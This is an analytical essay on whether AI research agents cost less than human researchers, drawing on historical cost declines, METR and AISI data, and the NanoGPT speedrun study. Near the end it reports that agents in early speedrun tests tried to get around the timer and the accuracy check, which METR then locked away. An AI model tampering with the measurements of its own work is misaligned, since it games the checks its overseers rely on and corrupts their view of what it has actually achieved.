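If an agent starts at 10 times the human cost, it reaches parity in 12 months if its cost falls by a factor of 10 per year, and in 17 months if it falls by a factor of 5. Starting at 100 times the human cost doubles the wait. If a lab's only gains came from algorithmic efficiency, which the MIT team estimates at about 3 times per year, it would need 25 months to close a tenfold gap.

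The wait could also be shorter, because AI prices fall fastest at first. If the decline slows steadily from Roodman and Bye's initial rate to their two-year rate, a tenfold gap closes in about seven months.

The table shows how long a tenfold fall would take at the rates of earlier technologies.

| Technology | Period | Factor by which cost fell each year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
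| Light, in hours of work | 1800–1900 | 1.03 | 72 years |
| Light, in hours of work | 1900–1992 | 1.09 | 28 years |
| Solar panels | 1980–2013 | 1.1 | 23 years |
| Computing | 1945–1980 | 1.4 | 6 years |
| Computing | 1980–2006 | 1.9 | 3.6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2007–2011 | 5.5 | 16 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2011–2022 | 1.3 | 9 years |
| AI at fixed performance | Denain's estimate | 5 to 10 | 12 to 17 months |

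The time technologies actually took to match the cost of what they replaced varied even more than these rates, because some started much closer to that cost. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, found that light from kerosene lamps was cheaper than candlelight from the day the lamps went on sale. Gas light was cheap too, but the cost of installing pipes kept it out of many British homes until the 1890s, when gas companies introduced coin-operated meters.

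Mechanical calculators are the closest historical parallel to research agents, because they competed with people doing mental work. The oldest surviving one dates from 1642. Nordhaus estimates that inventors built fewer than 100 working machines before 1800, and an early model that sold about 500 units by 1865 probably lost money. It took until the late nineteenth century for the typical machine in his data to do calculations at about a third of a clerk's cost. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with a calculator added a column of figures six times as fast as a clerk without one.

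Solar power took decades to compete with coal. In 2013, 57 years after that first $256 price, solar electricity cost about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to an International Energy Agency projection that Farmer and Lafond cite. Nagy and colleagues put electricity from coal at about 5 cents at the power plant. But solar panels were useful long before they were cheap, starting in 1958 on a satellite, where coal power was impractical. A lab might likewise pay more than the human rate for an agent that finishes overnight, or for work it can't hire enough people to do.

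The first demonstration can also make a technology look more expensive than it is. The National Human Genome Research Institute puts the cost of the first human genome sequence at between $500 million and $1 billion. It estimated that a second one, using the methods available in 2003, would have cost about $50 million. Much of the original spending went toward work that nobody had to repeat, such as mapping the genome. A lab that builds custom software to get an agent through a new kind of task may see a similar drop in cost the second time.

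If the recent pace continues, AI prices could plausibly fall tenfold in 12 to 17 months. DNA sequencing prices fell that fast for several years, but the decline slowed suddenly after 2011. If AI price declines slowed as much, a tenfold drop would take about nine years.

Even a wait of 12 to 17 months is long compared with how fast agents' abilities grow. If their time horizon (the length of the longest tasks they can do) doubles every four to seven months, it will grow roughly 3- to 19-fold during the wait, and the tasks they have most recently become able to do may still cost more for agents to do than for people.

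### Where the comparison fails

If agents take over a large share of AI research, they could push down their own costs faster than we would expect from any historical rate. Earlier technologies such as solar panels did not design their own improvements. Computers are a partial exception, since engineers use them to design chips, but people still do much of the thinking. How much faster agents' costs would fall depends on the returns to research, which we can't estimate from the price histories of other technologies.

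Historical samples also favor technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data, and failed products rarely have such a record. Even among the 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond started with, one in five showed no significant fall in cost. The cost of nuclear power rose. Coal, which wasn't in that sample, costs about as much after inflation as it did in 1890. AI costs have already fallen steeply, so the risk is assuming that they will keep falling for as long as the costs of the most successful technologies did.

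Lower prices can also lead to higher spending. Fouquet and Pearson found that the price of light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while consumption rose 40,000-fold, so total spending rose about 13-fold after inflation. Population and income growth explain part of the increase, but people also responded strongly to price. When this response peaked in the nineteenth century, a 1% fall in price raised consumption by about 1.7%, which increased spending. If labs respond to cheaper agents in the same way, they will use more of their chips to run agents and have fewer left for experiments.

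A single buyer's spending doesn't always rise when prices fall. The National Human Genome Research Institute's yearly budget for its sequencing centers fell from about $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, while sequencing became thousands of times cheaper.

### What cheap sequencing did for genomics

The centers produced far more data even with the smaller budget. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the centers once measured their output in thousands of bases, and by 2017 they were producing trillions per quarter. Lower costs also changed what scientists could study. In the early 2000s, the centers moved from the first human genome to animals such as the chimpanzee, chicken and honeybee. By 2015 they were sequencing large numbers of people to look for genetic causes of common diseases.

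But NHGRI's cost figures leave out quality control, assembling the fragments, finding genetic variants and working out what they mean. If this work had cost $2,000 per genome in October 2011 and hadn't gotten any cheaper, the total cost per genome would have fallen less than fourfold by May 2022, from about $9,700 to $2,600, even though sequencing costs fell 14-fold. Making sequencing free would then have reduced the total by only another 22%.

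New treatments take longer still, because after researchers find a promising gene, they need years of laboratory work and clinical trials. The cost of sequencing has fallen 170,000-fold, but the number of new treatments has not grown nearly as much. AI research may have shorter delays, since labs can test many ideas in software, but a lab with cheap agents still has to run the experiments they propose and check the results.

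In computing, too, prices fell faster than results improved. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available per hour of work in the United States grew about a trillionfold from the mid-twentieth century to 2005. He warns that economic welfare did not grow as much, because the value of an extra calculation probably fell about as fast as its cost. The benefit also depended on how much of the economy used computers. Computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1% of the capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000, so the same percentage fall in price was worth roughly 20 times as much to the economy in 2000 as in 1945.

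## Benchmark records: what the most capable agents cost per task

A lab's wait for an affordable agent depends on what the agent costs when it can first do the job. The waiting times estimated from earlier technologies are based on a starting cost of ten times the human cost. METR's test records can be used to check that assumption, but two analyses of them reached opposite conclusions. In December 2025, Ord found signs that the best agents were getting more expensive relative to people and that some already cost as much as people. In March 2026, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from powerful AI, published a reanalysis estimating that the best agents cost roughly 3% as much as people, with no upward trend.

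If the first analysis is right, METR's time horizons increasingly exceed the length of tasks that anyone can afford to have agents do. If the second is right, agents are cheap as soon as they can do a task, so there is no wait for cost parity.

### How Ord measured hourly cost

Ord asked METR what it had spent on testing each model. METR told him that the totals would be misleading because it sometimes spends many times more than an agent needs. He instead used a chart published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizon an agent reaches within a given budget per task.

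Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Doubling both the budget and the task length leaves the hourly cost unchanged. The cost of human work roughly follows such a line, at $120 an hour at best, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves climb and then flatten.

Ord marked two points on each agent's curve. The sweet spot is where the agent's hourly cost is lowest. Doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon before this point and less than doubles it afterwards. The saturation point is where extra money has nearly stopped helping. He placed it where the slope falls to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord said the choice of a tenth is arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves visibly flatten.

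| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full 1.5-hour horizon |

Multiplying each rate by the task length gives the budget per task. GPT-5 needed about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour horizon, so a horizon 2.7 times as long required roughly 25 times as much money. o3 needed about $525 per task to reach a 1.5-hour horizon, while a person would cost $180 for a task of that length.

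Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflected spending that could not keep growing. He expected practical use of agents to fall increasingly behind their measured horizons.

He himself doubted the OpenAI prices because METR had apparently estimated them from o1, an older and expensive model. The true costs of o3 and GPT-5, the two most expensive models in the table, might be several times lower. A later METR chart covers more models and counts tokens instead of dollars. Models with longer horizons still tended to use more tokens, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller, which supports his suspicion about the prices.

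He also plotted cost against time horizon, but did not plot it against release date or fit a trend line. The claim that costs are rising over time therefore depends on newer models having longer horizons. Some curves jump at the end because certain models don't submit an answer until the budget has almost run out, which makes it hard to say where a plateau begins.

### Longer tasks and a larger share of human cost

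*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a February 2026 post that disputes Ord's conclusion, argues that an agent's bill can grow either because it takes on larger tasks or because it uses more inference on a task of a given size. Suppose an agent spends $4 on a one-hour task, and its successor spends $40 on a ten-hour task. If a person costs $120 an hour, both agents cost a thirtieth as much as a person. If the successor instead spends $400 on the ten-hour task, it costs a third as much. Developers can get gains by raising this ratio only until the agent costs as much as a person.

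The post's guess is that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on using far more compute relative to human cost. But its charts use invented data, so the post doesn't test this hypothesis. Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, too.

The two sides may agree about the flat part of an agent's curve. The post suggests that on tasks with easily checked answers, eight times as much inference compute may double the horizon over a wide range. Ord's two figures for GPT-5 imply that a doubling takes about ten times as much. They disagree about whether agents have to operate on that part of the curve to reach the horizons METR reports.

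### The reanalysis of METR's task data

The reanalysis used the individual runs that METR has made public. For each run, it estimated the agent's cost from the number of tokens used and divided that by the human cost of the same task. The cost ratio at a model's time horizon is the median ratio for solved tasks whose length was within about 30% of that horizon.

The leading models cost about 3% as much as human labor. At $120 an hour, a two-hour task that costs $240 in human labor would cost an agent about $7. The ratio did not rise as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among solved tasks, longer ones had lower ratios, probably because agents only manage the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

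A further test capped what an agent could spend at a fraction of the human cost of each task. The author defined an affordable time horizon as the longest task for which this product is at least 50%:

P(success) × P(cost is under the cap, given success)

Suppose an agent solves 60% of two-hour tasks, and 90% of those successes cost less than the cap. It then solves 54% of two-hour tasks under the cap, which is above the 50% threshold, so two hours is affordable. If it solves 52% of three-hour tasks and 94% of those successes cost less than the cap, it solves 49% under the cap, so three hours is just below the threshold.

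Redwood Research's reanalysis found that affordable horizons after 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, or grew 12- to 16-fold per year, both with no cost cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of human cost. Horizons at 80% reliability doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. A tight budget shortens the horizon on any given date, but on these figures it delays a lab only modestly. The strictest caps exclude some models, leaving fewer points for fitting the trend.

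### A worked example of the disagreement

The two analyses differ mainly in what they count as the cost of a task. Suppose an agent spends $5 for each hour the task would take a human, on every task it solves. It would spend $10 on a two-hour task and $40 on an eight-hour task.

METR runs an agent with one large budget. To draw the cost curve, it then calculates the horizon at each smaller budget by counting every run unfinished within that budget as a failure. At $10, all the eight-hour tasks count as failures, and the fitted curve might give a horizon of 1.5 hours. At $40, the agent finishes a few of the eight-hour tasks, which shifts the whole fitted curve and might raise the horizon to two hours.

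Ord's method divides the $40 budget by the two-hour horizon and gets $20 an hour, although the agent never spent more than $5 an hour on any task it solved. The budget has to cover the longest tasks that affect the curve, which are much longer than the horizon.

Similarly, GPT-5 solved tasks that take people one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method its horizon reaches that range only with a budget of more than $10. Above $10, its horizon grew from about 2 hours toward 3.5, mostly by solving tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours.

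The reanalysis also applied a simplified version of Ord's method to the newer data and got $5 to $59 an hour, depending on the model. Those figures were 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of the tasks each model solved near its horizon. An error that varies so much between models could easily create a trend or hide one.

The highest figure, $59, is about half the $120 human rate. So the claim that some agents already cost as much as people probably depended heavily on the estimated OpenAI prices, and it looks doubtful even if one accepts the method.

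Ord's figures are still useful as a measure of how large a budget a lab must allow on every task to get the full horizon that METR reports. They are a poor guide to what the lab will spend, because most successful runs finish well below that budget. Ord commented on drafts of the reanalysis, but that doesn't mean he accepts its conclusion.

### How far to trust the 3% figure

The most obvious problem with the 3% figure is that it covers only successes. A lab also pays for failures, and a failing agent may keep running until it has spent its whole budget. Suppose an agent solves half of all two-hour tasks, spending $7 on each success and its full $60 budget on each failure. Each success then costs the lab $67 on average, or 28% of the human cost. If the lab stops any run that reaches $15, the average falls to $22, or 9%.

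In the reanalysis, including failures raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they couldn't do, but made little difference for most other models. Ratios were also well below 1 at the 80% horizon, where agents solve most of the tasks and selection matters less. So counting only successes makes the ratios too low, but it probably doesn't explain the lack of an upward trend.

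Token prices are another weak point. METR's data give only the total number of tokens for each run, so the author multiplied it by the simple average of a model's input and output prices. This can be very inaccurate for agents, because most of the tokens they process are text they are rereading. For the earlier hypothetical job that cost $45 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the method would give $60 if the total excluded rereading and $1,140 if it included it. The author checked the method against a few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs and found it reasonable. The prices came from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, and for one older Claude model they were twice what Anthropic charged. Both errors would make agents look too expensive, so correcting them would strengthen the case that agents are cheap.

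METR also ran different models with different agent software. For GPT-5 it used Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the best-rated action, but the cost includes running every copy. For Claude Opus 4.5 METR used ReAct, a simple loop that takes one action at a time.

The choice of software seems to matter little for the time horizon. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared ReAct and Triframe with the developers' own products. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison did not settle how much the programs cost, because two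 programs with equal horizons can use very different numbers of tokens. According to the reanalysis, software would have to change costs manyfold to affect the trend.

The estimate of human cost may be the larger source of error in the ratio. METR thinks its task times probably overstate how long an expert would need, since the people it timed were new to the projects. If an experienced employee would take a quarter of the time, a ratio of 3% becomes 12%. If failures also triple the agent's cost, the ratio becomes 36%. The agent would still be much cheaper than the employee, but its cost would no longer be negligible to a lab.

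Checking the work also adds to the cost. If someone at $120 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing a $7 piece of work, the review costs $30, over four times as much as the agent. METR's tasks avoid this expense because software scores them. They are also tidier than most real work, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than scoring it automatically. A ratio measured on such tasks is therefore most believable for research work with a clear test of success, such as making a program run faster.

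### What more spending buys

At a cost ratio of 3%, a lab could spend about thirty times as much on each task before an agent cost as much as a person. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much larger budgets improve agents' results. In a note on measuring agents, METR (2026) says the cost ratio is the same at every level of performance only if the agent's curve of performance against cost is the human curve shifted by a constant factor. METR thinks agents' curves usually flatten sooner, so the ratio is low for moderate results and rises for better ones.

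The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured these curves more extensively than anyone else in this debate. Its March 2026 report, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, describes tests run with Irregular, an AI security company, in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

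These attempts were cheap in absolute terms, with an average run costing around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100 per run. But costs rise quickly when gains are logarithmic. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, that would be 40 million tokens per success at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one. Many short attempts would use fewer tokens per success, but some tasks can't be done in a short attempt.

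Irregular proposed tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Unlike the headline 3%, it includes failures. On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, because more attempts succeeded. It then rose, because the extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. A lab that finds the budget with the lowest cost per success for its own tasks can avoid much of the waste in the failure example above.

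A second study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured how token use varies with task length. It used the cheapest successful run for each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. Token use grew with human task time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed 5 to 10 times as many tokens. At a constant price per token, the cost ratio would stay level or fall by up to half with each tenfold increase in task length.

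This supports the reanalysis, and the cybersecurity tasks make it partly independent of METR's data. However, it has the same bias toward successes and is hard to extend to very long tasks. AISI's rounded examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. If these figures are taken literally, token use grows much faster with task length than the fitted relationship predicts, and the cost ratio would rise steeply.

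The Last Ones, a long task that simulates an attack on a computer network, allows a rough check of the 3% ratio in the reanalysis. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, which would cost $2,400 at $120 an hour. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If a successful run cost $60, that would be 2.5% of the human cost, though a model with higher token prices could cost several times more.

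The budget also affects how fast agents seem to improve. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

That doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that tight caps barely slow the trend, because the two caps work differently. AISI's lower limit was the same for every task, so it cut off more and more of the tasks that newer models could have done. The caps in the reanalysis rose with the human cost of the task. With human labor at $120 an hour, a cap of one thirty-second of the human cost is $7.50 for a two-hour task and $52.50 for a 14-hour task. Agents can apparently keep improving when their budget is a small fixed share of the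 human cost, but a fixed token limit eventually holds them back.

AISI's figures also show how Ord's calculation can produce a rising cost even though the tokens needed for a solved task grew no faster than the task's length. Dividing the token limit by the horizon gives 1.25 million tokens per hour at the lower limit and about 3.6 million at the higher one.

Larger budgets don't help on every benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task and budget limits mostly 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on hard math, command-line tasks, and expert-level questions from many fields. On a set of medical conversations, scores stopped rising within the usual budget.

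On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the models worked under two conditions. In one, they learned whether each submission was correct and could try again. In the other, they were told only that the submission had been received. Feedback helped most on the expert-level questions and on software repairs. Researchers rarely have an answer key, but they sometimes have a close substitute, such as a measure of how well a small model trained. Spending more on agents should help most in research where such a substitute exists.

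Extra tokens helped much less on METR's own tasks. When METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from the usual 8 million tokens to 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. The difference may be partly because METR started from a high limit, while many of AISI's gains came below 10 million tokens. Opus 4.5 is also an older model, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually achieve more with large budgets, by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

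### Costs of the newest agents

The reanalysis dates from March 2026 and covers no models released since. Repeating it for newer models would be difficult with the same tasks, because the method needs many tasks close to a model's time horizon. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because of its task set.

According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, from July, doubled the score of Opus 4.8 on Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task and needed 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, cost more per task than its predecessor when Artificial Analysis tested it. Neither comparison includes a human cost for the same tasks, so neither gives a ratio of agent cost to human cost. METR's newer measure, the expenditure horizon, compares agents and people at the same budget,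 but its first results did not include Opus 5.

Epoch AI's objection to Ord's analysis was that the same work should soon cost less, whatever a new agent costs at launch. If the true ratio for a newly possible task is as high as 36%, a fivefold yearly decline would bring it to about 7% after a year. The cost of human review and experiments would then matter far more than the price of the agent.

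## Experiments that give agents and humans the same budget

The cost ratios from METR's task data show what an agent spends to pass a test that a person has also passed. They leave out the cost of experiments. They also leave out any improvement beyond a pass, which is fine for a job like fixing a bug, but much of AI research has no fixed end point. A team that has made a training run 1% faster can look for another 1%, and its lab has to decide how long to keep funding the work and whether to spend the money on people or agents.

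Researchers give agents and people the same open-ended problem and plot how far each gets at every level of spending, which produces two curves instead of a pass rate. If the pass mark were a 5% speedup, an agent that found 4.9% for $100 and one that found nothing for $10,000 would both fail. The curves show the difference between them, which is why METR expects to need fewer runs to tell two models apart. They also show whether the better choice depends on the budget. In tests up to mid-2026, the better agents led on small budgets and people led on large ones.

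### RE-Bench and PaperBench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

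Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the same pattern in *PaperBench*, where agents had to reproduce published machine-learning papers from scratch. On the few papers that human researchers also attempted, OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first, but the humans overtook it after about 24 hours. After 48 hours, the humans had scored about 41%, compared with 27% for o1.

Those agents are long out of date, so we can learn little about current ones from the crossing points of eight and 24 hours. The shape of the curves has mattered more. Agents improved quickly and then leveled off, while people kept improving. Neither study counted the cost of the chips used in experiments or used the crossing point to measure an agent's ability.

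### Why a second run does not double the gain

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person picks slowly but can reach every apple. An agent is like a robot that picks faster but can't reach above a certain height, so a second robot with the same reach soon runs out of apples too.

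The share of improvements still undiscovered is:

share left = λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that the agent can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements per dollar. The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only humans can find.

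Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and finds those five times as fast per dollar as a person does. If a person finds a tenth of what remains for each $1,000 (r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 0.5, in thousands of dollars), the formula gives these results:

| Spending | Found by people alone | Found by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 18% | 25% |
| $4,000 | 33% | 35% |
| $6,000 | 45% | 38% |
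| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |

The agent finds 25% of the improvements with its first $2,000. The next $2,000 adds 9 percentage points, and the $2,000 after that adds 3. People catch up with the agent at a budget of about $4,400.

A lab should stop paying for the agent well before that point. It gets the most for its money by spending on the agent until another dollar would find more if it went to a person. Cunningham and Shetty derive the switching point:

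agent spending at the switch = (1 / r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

In the example this is about $1,960. The lab should spend up to that amount on the agent and anything beyond it on people. If it splits $10,000 this way, it finds about 66% of the improvements, compared with 63% if it spends everything on people. It would have to spend about $10,900 on people alone to find as many, so the agent saves it roughly $900. That saving is about a fifth of the $4,400 at which the curves cross, so the crossing point can greatly overstate what an agent is worth.

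How an agent compares with people also depends on who has already worked on the program. Earlier human work uses up easy and hard improvements in equal proportion, so it doesn't change the comparison. Earlier work by agents uses up only the easy ones, so an agent will look worse on a program that other agents have already improved than on one that only people have worked on.

Some evidence supports this picture. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Most were adjustments to existing settings, and Karpathy called them real but not groundbreaking. But an agent's gains aren't always small. Google's AlphaEvolve made an important piece of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23% faster.

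Cunningham and Shetty are much less sure about the limit of what agents can achieve. In one passage, they estimate that agents in March 2026 could find improvements to a well-optimized program worth about a week of professional work. In another, they put the figure at about a month, which they describe as a very loose reading of the evidence.

The model implies that each new generation of agents produces a jump in progress, after which people continue to make progress at their old proportional rate. Progress sustains itself only if the improvements agents find make the next generation capable enough to find even more, so that each doubling of the time horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond current agents' abilities, which nobody has measured.

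The model treats thinking as the only limit on progress, although labs also need chips for experiments. It assumes that finding one improvement does not make others easier to find, but in practice a human discovery can create new work for agents. It also covers only agents working alone and leaves out the gains people get from using them as assistants.

### What a 1% speedup costs people

In July 2026 METR turned the crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which humans catch up with an agent that was ahead on smaller budgets. METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under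 two.

The team estimated the human curve from work that contributors had already done, rather than hiring people to compete against the agents. Two of the most active contributors estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total. Those records produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Much of that time went into ideas that failed.

The team also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours of work behind every record from its code and discussion. These estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%. For the six records with both kinds of estimate, the model's total was about 37% too low, so the team multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

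The cost of each 1% gain stayed surprisingly steady as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Earlier gains cost far less, about $200 per 1%, because contributors were mostly adopting techniques others had already developed. By the same method, the human work on all 82 records came to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

The $2,500 estimate is probably too low, as METR acknowledges. It leaves out the research by others that contributors drew on, and most of the time contributors spent thinking between records. One contributor put that thinking time at about 500 hours over a year. Spread over their 18 records, it would add about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours per record from the interviews.

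The human figure also excludes computing costs, while the agents' figure includes them. This difference matters less, because the two contributors each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, which would add less than a tenth to the cost of their labor. They mostly worked on one chip at a time, and one of them said ideas were the bottleneck, not compute.

### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

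Six models started from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on its tokens and experiments over five days. METR gave each agent 32 H100 chips and software for running many trials at once. The software also prompted agents to keep going, because they often declared themselves finished too early.

Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the fastest result will often keep one that was just lucky. The team therefore reran each reported improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

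The two best agents were Claude Opus 4.8, with a speedup of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5, with a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. At the assumed human rate, people would charge about $3,750 for a 1.5% speedup. Letting Opus 4.8 spend its full $10,000 would cost a lab well over twice that.

A speedup is also worth less if the project can't accept the code behind it. The contest's maintainer reviewed the two models' changes and judged that the project could accept about 70% of the ideas, but these produced only about 60% of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. The usable gains were therefore roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, or about $2,250 and $1,250 of human work.

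The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips, which gained about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 had found the problem by studying step times in its training logs. Opus 4.8's best idea shortened the training schedule and gave more of it to the final stage, for a gain of 0.6% to 0.8%. The maintainer rejected changes that fitted the test too closely, such as freezing part of the model when it was very close to the target. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", in his words, and less likely to help with other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings.

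Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If the rest was spent on tokens, a tenfold fall in token prices would cut the cost of these runs by only 9% to 27%. We can therefore infer little from the last section's 3% cost ratio about research that needs many trial runs.

The setup was probably wasteful, since agents with constant access to 32 chips had little reason to choose experiments carefully. But METR doubts that a less wasteful setup would change the horizons much, and a rough calculation supports this. If Opus 4.8 had found its whole 1.5% improvement at no cost, people would still have caught up at $3,750, slightly above the measured $3,300. An agent has to find more improvements to get a much longer horizon.

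### How much depends on the assumed human cost

Because the human cost is so uncertain, the team recalculated the horizons of the two best models with a lower and a higher figure.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people cost four times as much as assumed, the horizons rise about fourfold. If they cost 60% less, Opus 4.8's horizon falls by a factor of 28, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of it. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 spending limit, so it apparently relies on extrapolating the agent's curve past the end of the run.

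METR argues that the speedup at the crossing point should be steadier than the dollar figure. This holds when the assumed human cost is raised, but not when it is lowered. Dividing each horizon by the human cost shows that Opus 4.8 and people match at a speedup of 1.3% under the middle assumption, 1.4% under the highest, and only 0.1% under the lowest. Since the omissions in the human estimate mostly make people look too cheap, the true horizons are more likely to be above $3,300 than far below it. But a longer horizon would not mean that the agents had found more, because Opus 4.8's gain would still be about 1.5%, on a program that people had made more than 30 times as fast.

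### What the speedrun can and cannot stand for

The contest is relevant to the work of AI labs. Speedrun contributors invented Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. But a speedrun trial takes less than two minutes and produces a clear score, while a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to learn whether a change to a leading model's training works. METR warns that choosing problems with cheap, clear feedback could make agents look more useful than they are.

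Other features of the test could make agents look worse. Record 78 already included improvements by AI, among them record 72, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. Each model's curve also came from a single long run. METR points out in its note on measuring agents that people and agents plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, so an agent given only $1,000 might have done better than the same agent did after the first $1,000 of a longer run.

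Training on the speedrun could distort the result in either direction. In trial runs from a much older record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used techniques from later records, so the team discarded those runs. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after number 78 when the team asked about them, so the reported gains were probably real discoveries. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train models on the speedrun. If they do, an agent might do unusually well at first because of that training. It might also have fewer improvements left to find if its developer has already used it to improve the same code.

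In early versions of the test, the agents also tried to cheat by looking for ways around the timer and the accuracy check, so METR moved both into files the agents couldn't edit. Companies that let agents optimize their own training code face the same problem and have to pay someone to protect the measurements.

### Newer models and the November 2026 report

The study left out three models released around the same time: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder suggested that they might do much better. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, while Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. Learning by trial and error could also help in the speedrun, though this is a guess. As of November 22, METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal publications, included no expenditure horizon for any newer model. The list leaves out METR's main research posts,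 so METR may have published a later measurement elsewhere.

In METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models usually match or beat skilled people tested on the same coding and optimization tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the models' time horizons were as long as 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

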